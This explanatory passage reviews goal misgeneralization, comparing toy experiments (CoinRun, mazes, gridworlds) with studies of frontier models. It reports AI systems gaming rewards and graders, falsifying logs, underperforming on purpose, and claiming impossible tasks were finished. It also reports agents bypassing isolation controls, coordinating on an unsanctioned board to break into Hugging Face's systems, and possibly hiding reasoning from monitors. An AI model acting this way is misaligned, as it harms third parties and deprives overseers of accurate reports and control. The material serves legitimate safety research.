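A result doesn't count as goal misgeneralization if the agent never learned the task or did nothing wrong in the test. Brown and Young deliberately gave their test mazes no intended goal, so their results don't meet this criterion. A low score can also mislead if the test is harder than the training, as with the unsolvable mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

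The agents in lava world do not show robust capabilities. It is harder to judge whether image classifiers do. Shah and colleagues list a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and they interpret its proxy goal as detecting rulers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the same classifier to show that a wrong goal can be hard to separate from a loss of capability, since a classifier that looks for rulers also becomes bad at recognizing cancer. The distinction is clearer for an agent that needs many skills to pursue the wrong goal.

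The attributable-goal criterion is the strictest. A yellow-line agent that navigates well but goes to each object half the time fails it because the agent shows no preference. On a strict reading, a model that always answers A also fails, because choosing A is a trivial task, even though the model does it perfectly. Monster Gridworld meets the criterion only loosely. Shah and colleagues describe the proxy goal as collecting both apples and shields, but they don't report how close the agent came to the best possible score on that mixed task.

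An experiment can meet this criterion without showing much about what is inside the network. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* argues that the examples published by 2023 conclusively showed only behavioural goal misgeneralization. It quotes Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who thought a proper diagnosis would need better tools for examining networks.

A case can also meet the criteria without meeting Shah and colleagues' definition. For example, the sphere-visiting agent visibly keeps its ability to cross difficult terrain, so it has robust capabilities, but it may fail the definition's quick-tuning test.

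### Controls

Training another agent directly on the test situations shows how well the same kind of network can do there. The agents trained on 200-step episodes in Monster Gridworld and those trained only on distinguishing levels in the corner maze were controls of this kind. Such a control doesn't show that the failing agent itself had the necessary ability. Briefly retraining that agent gives better evidence, as when Mishra and colleagues retrained their biased models for 200 steps.

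Experimenters also need to know how often an agent would succeed by accident. The CoinRun experiment measures this with an invisible coin.

A further test can distinguish the suspected proxy from other goals that would explain the same behaviour. The permeable wall distinguished a goal of moving right from a goal of reaching the wall. Swapping the two career options distinguished a preference for the letter A from a preference for killing. The biased model chose killing 71% to 92% of the time in one order and 0% to 7% in the other (95% intervals), a gap so wide that the small sample hardly matters. But the test used only one question, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer others.

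Repeating the training with many random seeds shows whether the result depends on chance in training, which running many test episodes on one agent cannot show. Shah and colleagues tested the sphere-visiting agent with 100 random seeds for each kind of partner, but those seeds varied the test worlds, not the agent's training. Their tests measure that agent's behavior precisely but don't show whether another training run would have produced the same habit. Discarding the best and worst agents, as they did for Monster Gridworld, makes the averages steadier but could also remove the one agent that had learned something different.

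Finally, experimenters should check the exact input the agent receives, since shrinking the maze images erased many of the yellow-line agent's targets. With language models, they should also check that the scoring program can parse the answers. Mishra and colleagues left their smallest model out of the test on non-mathematical subjects because the program could not parse most of its answers. Scoring those answers as wrong would have made a formatting problem look like a loss of knowledge.

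Language models have preferences before the experiment begins, and a model might already favour option A. Experimenters therefore also need to check whether the preference came from their training. Mishra and colleagues tracked their models' answers during training and found that the strong preference for A developed then.

### Correcting for accidental success

The yellow-line maze is small, so agents sometimes touch an object by accident. The share of episodes in which an agent touches the gem first would therefore range from a floor of about 20%, for an agent that pursues only the line, to a ceiling of about 80%, for one that pursues only the gem.

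Suppose an agent touches the gem first in 62% of episodes (an invented figure). Its corrected preference is

(observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (62 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 42 / 60 = 70%.

The agent shows 70% of a full preference for the gem. This number can be read as the share p of episodes in which the agent sets out for the gem, if it sets out for the line in the rest. It then touches the gem first with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.62 when p is 0.7. The formula has the same form as the affinity score in Tree Gridworld, where a random policy set the lower bound and a greedy policy set the upper bound.

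The correction also magnifies errors. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error of the 62% is about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 raises it to about 2.6, so a 95% interval for the corrected preference runs from roughly 65% to 75%. Errors in the floor and ceiling also change the result. If their true values were 15% and 85%, the corrected preference would be 67%, and with 25% and 75% it would be 74%.

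A corrected score above 100% means one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, an agent that touched the gem first in 86% of episodes would score 110%, perhaps because it steered around the line.

Some CoinRun results look different under the same formula. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but its corrected score is only 8% when the floor is their scripted player's 55.50% and the ceiling is 100%. Even that may be too high, since the script was worse at staying alive than the agent. A floor should come from a player with similar skills on the same levels.

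### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases. "Perfect" means that the agent lost no reward in training by pursuing the proxy. The number of seeds is the number of separately trained agents in each setting, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Kind of proxy | Correlation in training | Source of the shift | Built or found | Seeds | Strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, original | Direction | Perfect | Coin moved | Standard training levels, built test | Several, number not given | Permeable end wall |
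| CoinRun, replication | Direction or place | Perfect | Coin moved | Standard training levels, built test | 10 | Invisible coin |
| Cheese in the Corner | Place | Perfect or imperfect, as set | Cheese moved | Built | 8 | Agents trained only on distinguishing levels |
| Yellow line, small maze | Visible feature | Perfect | Line and gem replace the yellow line | Built | 100 | Invisible object |
| Keys and chests, original | Useful means | Imperfect | Keys become plentiful | Built | Several, number not given | Comparison with return in training |
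| Monster Gridworld | Useful means | Imperfect | Agent destroys the monsters | Built | 10, with 8 kept | Agents trained on long episodes |
| Tree Gridworld | Excess of a rewarded activity | Close until the agent becomes skilled | Agent fells the trees | Built | One run shown, others similar | Affinity at fixed numbers of trees |
| Following a partner | Useful means | Perfect while the partner is present | Misleading partner | Found | One agent, 100 test seeds | Expert and random partners |
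| Gopher's questions | Useful means | Perfect in the examples | No unknowns | Built | One model, 100 prompts | Expressions with one or three unknowns |
| Answer always A | Position | Perfect | Answer positions vary | Built | 3 per model | Same questions with varied positions |
| Two goals in sequence | Visible feature | Perfect | New pairs of objects | Built | 1 per history | Predicting choices left out of the fit |

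None of these cases has every control. The only one in the table that researchers found rather than built used a single trained agent, while the yellow-line maze, with the most seeds, is among the most artificial. Training time partly explains the difference in the number of agents, since a small maze takes minutes to learn and the sphere world needs far more training. The original keys-and-chests result has the weakest support. It lacks a comparison with an agent trained on plentiful keys, which would have shown how much of the drop in return was due to surplus keys.

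### Why built failures give no base rate

Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. They say these examples therefore provide little information about its base rate, which is the share of trained systems, or of changes in their circumstances, that lead to it.

Readers can estimate how often a change to a system exposes a proxy goal only if experimenters report their failed attempts as well as their successes. Suppose one team studies systems in which one change in two exposes a proxy goal, and another studies systems in which only one in fifty does. If each team keeps trying changes until it has a good example and then publishes only that example, readers will see one success from each. The DeepMind experimenters mention their abandoned ideas but don't say how many there were.

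The risk from a system in use depends on how likely a feature that stayed fixed in training is to change, and on how likely the system is to pursue a proxy competently when it does. The experimenters who moved the coin made the change certain and chose a feature they expected the agent to rely on. Their results can measure how often agents fail under that particular change, but not how often such changes happen or how agents respond to a typical one.

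Researchers can repeat an experiment to measure how often a result occurs in that particular setup. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 100 seeds, which let them estimate how often one training procedure produces a preference for the gem. Mishra and colleagues compared how ten models responded to the same bias, but they describe that bias as deliberately strong, and a weaker one might affect fewer models.

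Looking only at systems in use would introduce the opposite bias. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no harm from goal misgeneralization outside demonstrations as of 2023. It also notes that developers are unlikely to release a system whose wrong goal makes it visibly bad at its job. The obvious failures are therefore missing from the systems in use.

### Varying many fixed features

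Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied in a test. The experimenters would start with a system that nobody designed to fail and list the features that never changed during its training. They would then vary these features one at a time and classify each result by rules set beforehand.

In standard CoinRun, the agent always starts on the left, every level has one coin, the coin is always yellow and the end wall is always solid. The published experiments mostly vary the coin's position. A systematic study might also vary the other features, including those that nobody expects to matter, for example by adding a second coin, changing the coin's colour or starting the agent on the right.

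Suppose such a study varied 40 features and found goal misgeneralization for 3, capability failure for 9 and no problem for 28 (all invented figures). The estimated fraction of features that cause goal misgeneralization would be 3/40, or 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 20%. Even a low fraction could matter if many features change at once. If ten features changed and each independently had a 7.5% chance of causing goal misgeneralization, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54%. This estimate is rough, because real-world changes often occur together and their effects may interact.

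Making the list would be the hardest part. Anyone can lower the fraction by adding irrelevant features, such as slightly different shades of yellow. Outside a game, the possible features have no clear limit. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries as features that stay fixed while a system trains. A fairer list might come from people who don't know how the system behaves, or from records of what changed after earlier systems went into use.

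Brown and Young took the most similar approach, testing every agent on all 276 pairs of objects instead of selecting pairs that exposed a failure. But they varied only colours and shapes, and their test mazes had no right answer, so the fraction can't be calculated from their results. A study that measured the fraction could repeat the same list of changes on larger versions of the same system, which would also address another question Shah and colleagues raise, how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

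## How well the toy cases stand for frontier systems

*Frontier* systems are the most capable AI models of their time, and researchers have studied none of them as thoroughly as they have studied the maze agents. Training a frontier model a hundred times to see how the random seed affects it would cost far too much, and outsiders rarely know exactly what its training rewarded. Judging how far the small experiments apply requires comparing the two kinds of training, then looking at the few cases in which researchers have tested or investigated a frontier model.

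### What carries over

Frontier models go through several stages of training, which Brown and Young list as pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each later stage trains a model that already has tendencies from the earlier ones. Similarly, the maze agents still valued their first goal after training on a second.

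Reinforcement learning selects behavior only by the reward it earns, whether the learner is a maze agent or a language model. When several goals would earn the same reward on the training tasks, the reward doesn't determine which one the system learns. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that developers train on a selected set of tasks, so a distribution shift between training and use is inevitable.

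The selected tasks will all share some features. Developers can vary many of these once they think of them, but every episode of reinforcement learning gets a score, because scoring is part of the method. Researchers call whatever produces the score the *grader*, whether it is a program that runs tests, a person or another model. Reinforcement learning by itself can't teach a model how to behave when nothing is grading it, just as CoinRun's training levels couldn't teach the agent what to do about a coin in the middle of a level.

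### What pretraining and variety change

The CoinRun agent started with random weights and learned about coins and walls only from pixels and points. A language model has processed a lot of text about what people want before it receives its first reward. This should make crude proxies less likely, because the model doesn't have to discover the intended goal from the reward. For example, the larger Qwen models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment mostly kept solving the problems even when the right answer was always A.

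*Demand characteristics* argues that language models learn about human ratings, reward models and tests of alignment during pretraining. It compares them to people in psychology experiments, who guess what a study is about and change their behaviour to match. Reinforcement learning can then amplify reasoning about what is being evaluated, because this reasoning happens to produce high-scoring outputs. The CoinRun agent could not have learned the goal of pleasing the grader in this way, because nothing in its experience represented a grader.

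Frontier models also train on far more varied tasks than any toy agent. Variety discourages proxies tied to a particular feature, as when longer episodes corrected the shield-collecting agents of Shah and colleagues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that variety may not discourage the goal of pleasing the grader, and they expect more reinforcement learning to encourage it. Working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly every kind of task, unlike a trick that is useful in only a few.

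If the reward is the grader's judgment, a policy that pleases the grader as much as possible also earns the most reward in every task, so no training task can distinguish the two goals. Even an adversary like the one in the cheese maze would find nothing to correct. But a model won't necessarily learn the proxy, because, as Højmark and colleagues note, it can consistently earn high reward without representing its grader at all.

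### Models that notice tests and reason in words

Language models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, which a maze agent can't do, and this makes their proxy goals harder to detect. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. This part aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. Over its course, the share of responses to alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no tasks like those in the tests.

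Simply telling a model that its grader and its user want different things is an unreliable test. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models treat the stated conflict as a trap. In one, GPT-5.5 decides it is being tested and writes code in the style the user prefers. Barzdukas and colleagues expect more capable models to notice the differences between training tasks and real ones more easily, and suspect this will make generalization harder to control.

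Reasoning in words makes some proxies easier to detect, because researchers can read it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as what a hidden test might check. During o3's training, metagaming increased on tests of both capability and alignment. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

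Reading a model's reasoning takes care, though. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice that words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to refer to oversight. A model may also leave such reasoning unwritten. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor reading the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

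Language and tools also let a model do much more in pursuit of a proxy goal. A mouse with the wrong goal can only walk to the wrong square, but a language model agent can write programs and enlist other agents. This has more effect on how much damage a proxy goal could do than on how likely a model is to learn one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

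In one version of the experiment, the researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing lists in Python and users prefer another. A language model expands this description into about 4,600 documents for each party, such as news articles and internal memos. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The model is also less likely to dismiss these claims as a test than if they appeared in its prompt, because it learns them in training.

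The opposing party is there for a reason. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style, it might infer that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. With the two in conflict, the researchers can measure which party the model follows:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where f is a feature of the code, G is the grader, D is the other party and R is the share of the model's solutions that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

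Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four *checkpoints* of o3, which are copies saved at different points in the training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They tested three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed on the other two.

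They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
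|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, for coding style because a percentage near 0 or 100 can get only slightly closer to that limit. For the late checkpoint, the difference in log-odds is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

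This experiment is the closest published counterpart, in a frontier model, to moving the coin in CoinRun. The documents separate the grader's wishes from the developers', much as the CoinRun experimenters separated the coin from the wall, and the late checkpoint mostly follows the grader. The beliefs were swapped between copies of the model, so a general tendency to break promises can't explain the gap.

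To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers suspect that this copy had learned its role poorly, since the original model already favoured the grader.

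The o3 results are also limited because they come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the measurements became reliable, and the checkpoints had not undergone safety training. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noted that the released o3 scored lower than two of the checkpoints on a simple test of such reasoning, and concluded that safety training was probably the reason.

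### When the reward itself may be wrong

CoinRun's reward is simple enough for anyone to check, but a frontier model's reward comes from many graders, some of which make mistakes. If the model later pursues a high score in ways its developers dislike, the cause may be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both.

As with InstructGPT, the diagnosis depends on whether training rewarded the behavior. If graders mistakenly rewarded cheating and the model cheats on similar tasks, the failure is specification gaming. If graders never rewarded cheating, but the model learned to aim for a high score and cheats when it can fool the scorer, the failure is goal misgeneralization. If graders rewarded cheating in a few tasks and the model extends it to very different ones, the failure involves both.

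A few faulty graders could be enough to start a model aiming for the score. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can honestly solve 70% of its training tasks and that a flaw in 2% of the tasks lets a cheat succeed every time. A policy that always works honestly earns an average reward of 0.700. A policy that aims for the score cheats on the flawed tasks and works honestly on the rest, which earns 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.706.

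If the two policies start with equal shares, the rule from the Alice and Bob experiment gives the score-seeking policy a 90% share after about 1,100 updates. Alice needed only about 11 because her advantage was a hundred times larger. With no flawed tasks, the two policies would earn the same reward and their shares would not change. The 2% of rewards that are faulty therefore determine which policy wins. A penalty for detected cheating could reverse the result.

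Højmark and colleagues found evidence that faulty rewards can have such a general effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to earn reward by tampering with the tests. Højmark's team then measured how far these models followed the grader on a harmless question of coding style. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the altered gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats that the models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than a particular cheat.

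Reward hacking and reward-seeking can also occur separately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. They add that even with a perfect grader, a model could misgeneralize in situations where nothing is grading it.

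Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Expected from specification gaming | Expected from goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that such conduct received in training | High, because of a faulty grader | Low, or the conduct never occurred |
| Retraining with the faulty graders corrected | The conduct largely disappears | The conduct remains |
| Tasks in which the conduct appears | Similar to those where it earned reward | Include tasks where it never earned reward |

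Researchers can separately investigate whether the model is pursuing the score or following a habit by changing what it believes about the grader, or by giving it tasks that it has good reason to think nobody will score.

For o3, there is some evidence of the kind in the table's top row. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the rate of observed successful reward hacking stayed very low over the part of training they studied, even as the model reasoned more about its graders. Rewards for cheating are therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase in this reasoning, unless many cheats went unnoticed. Thinking about the grader can also help a model earn reward for correct work, since guessing what a hidden test will check often helps it find mistakes in a program. On this evidence, goal misgeneralization explains the late checkpoint's behaviour better than specification gaming does.

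### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models independently of their developers, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

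The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

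The model plainly departed from what the task designers intended, but the evaluation doesn't show whether this was specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. METR focused on capability rather than alignment, and its published summary does not trace the cheating to particular rewards in training. If OpenAI's graders had often let such cheating pass, specification gaming would be enough to explain it. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not measure a fixed tendency.

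It is also unclear whether the model could have solved the same tasks honestly, which matters for Shah and colleagues' definition. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would help answer this. If the model then succeeded, it had the ability to solve them honestly but had used the loopholes instead. If it failed, researchers would have to ask whether it could at least have reported that it couldn't finish.

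### Agents that studied their scorer

The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is better evidence of what a frontier model may be pursuing. During cybersecurity evaluations, the agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and says an internal research model was mainly responsible.

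Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

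Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon had answers that would probably have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and spent days trying to satisfy that check. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented one. This resembles the experiments of Højmark and colleagues, except that here the agents had formed the false belief themselves. An attempt to satisfy an imagined scorer explains this conduct better than a simple habit of repeating what had earned reward before.

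As with the mouse in the maze, several tendencies describe the agents' behaviour better than a single goal, such as a high score for oneself, does. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others, perhaps partly because they had little to lose. Some believed that their own attempts were already spoiled, and others had almost used up their budgets. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, and one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases.

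The agents also knew what their developers wanted. Their instructions said that only one route to a solution would count, and METR found that they recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks. They had the intended concept, as one would expect after pretraining, but it did not determine what they did. When a task was impossible, they could have stopped and said so.

Faulty rewards probably contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. To that extent the case is specification gaming, although for the behaviour to spread from a training environment to another company's systems would also involve generalization.

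Persistence may be a clearer example of a proxy goal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls persistence valuable but able to amplify misalignment. If nearly all the training tasks had solutions, continuing until the grader accepted the result would have been the right policy in training, and it would have conflicted with the intended goal only when a task was impossible. That explanation depends on how many training tasks were impossible and how graders scored an honest admission of failure. If an honest admission scored lower than a convincing pretence of success, the reward would again be at fault.

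METR's investigation did not cover how the conduct arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Training records could show how much of it came from faulty rewards. The conclusions about motive also need some caution, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

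### Whether to expect proxy goals in frontier models

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because developers keep expanding reinforcement learning and models are becoming better at recognizing their situation. They also worry that alignment training may teach a model only what its graders want in particular tests.

The best reply is that developers don't release models straight after capability training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the deployed model on several tests, and found that the results differed greatly:

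| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

Later training greatly improved the model's results on the log test, which shows that it can remove misaligned behavior in some situations. But it didn't remove the behavior everywhere, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight on the log test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

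Metagaming also seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures leave out reasoning that the models didn't write down, and everyday requests may seldom bring out a conflict between pleasing a grader and helping a user. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that stressful tests show a model's typical behaviour. Højmark and colleagues themselves describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user's satisfaction when it chats.

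*Demand characteristics* makes a different objection. It reanalyses the o3 checkpoints' behaviour and argues that it is better explained by a habit of inferring what a test's designers are looking for than by *scheming*, in which a model pursues hidden aims of its own. The behaviour would then require no misaligned goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results are consistent with this explanation. They found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious character, and they leave open whether it cares about the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

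The objection is a persuasive argument against reading a secret plan into these results, but a weaker one against goal misgeneralization. Under the behavioural definitions, a model that competently does whatever the test seems to reward is following a proxy, regardless of what inside the model produces the behaviour. That proxy can fail when the model misjudges the test or concludes that nobody is checking. The cause of the behaviour still matters for predicting how far the failure would go. A model that pursues a hidden aim might have reason to seek power once the task is over, while one that only guesses what the task rewards has no evident reason to.

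The toy experiments don't show how often goal misgeneralization occurs, but this objection is weaker for the o3 results because OpenAI trained o3 to improve its capabilities rather than to demonstrate a failure.

Evidence from future models may be harder to interpret. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because OpenAI would probably have noticed worse tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a similar warning in the model's system card, that a model may know it is being tested even if it seldom says so. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle whether a model has become better behaved or better at hiding its faults, because that would require deep access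 to the developer's internal systems.
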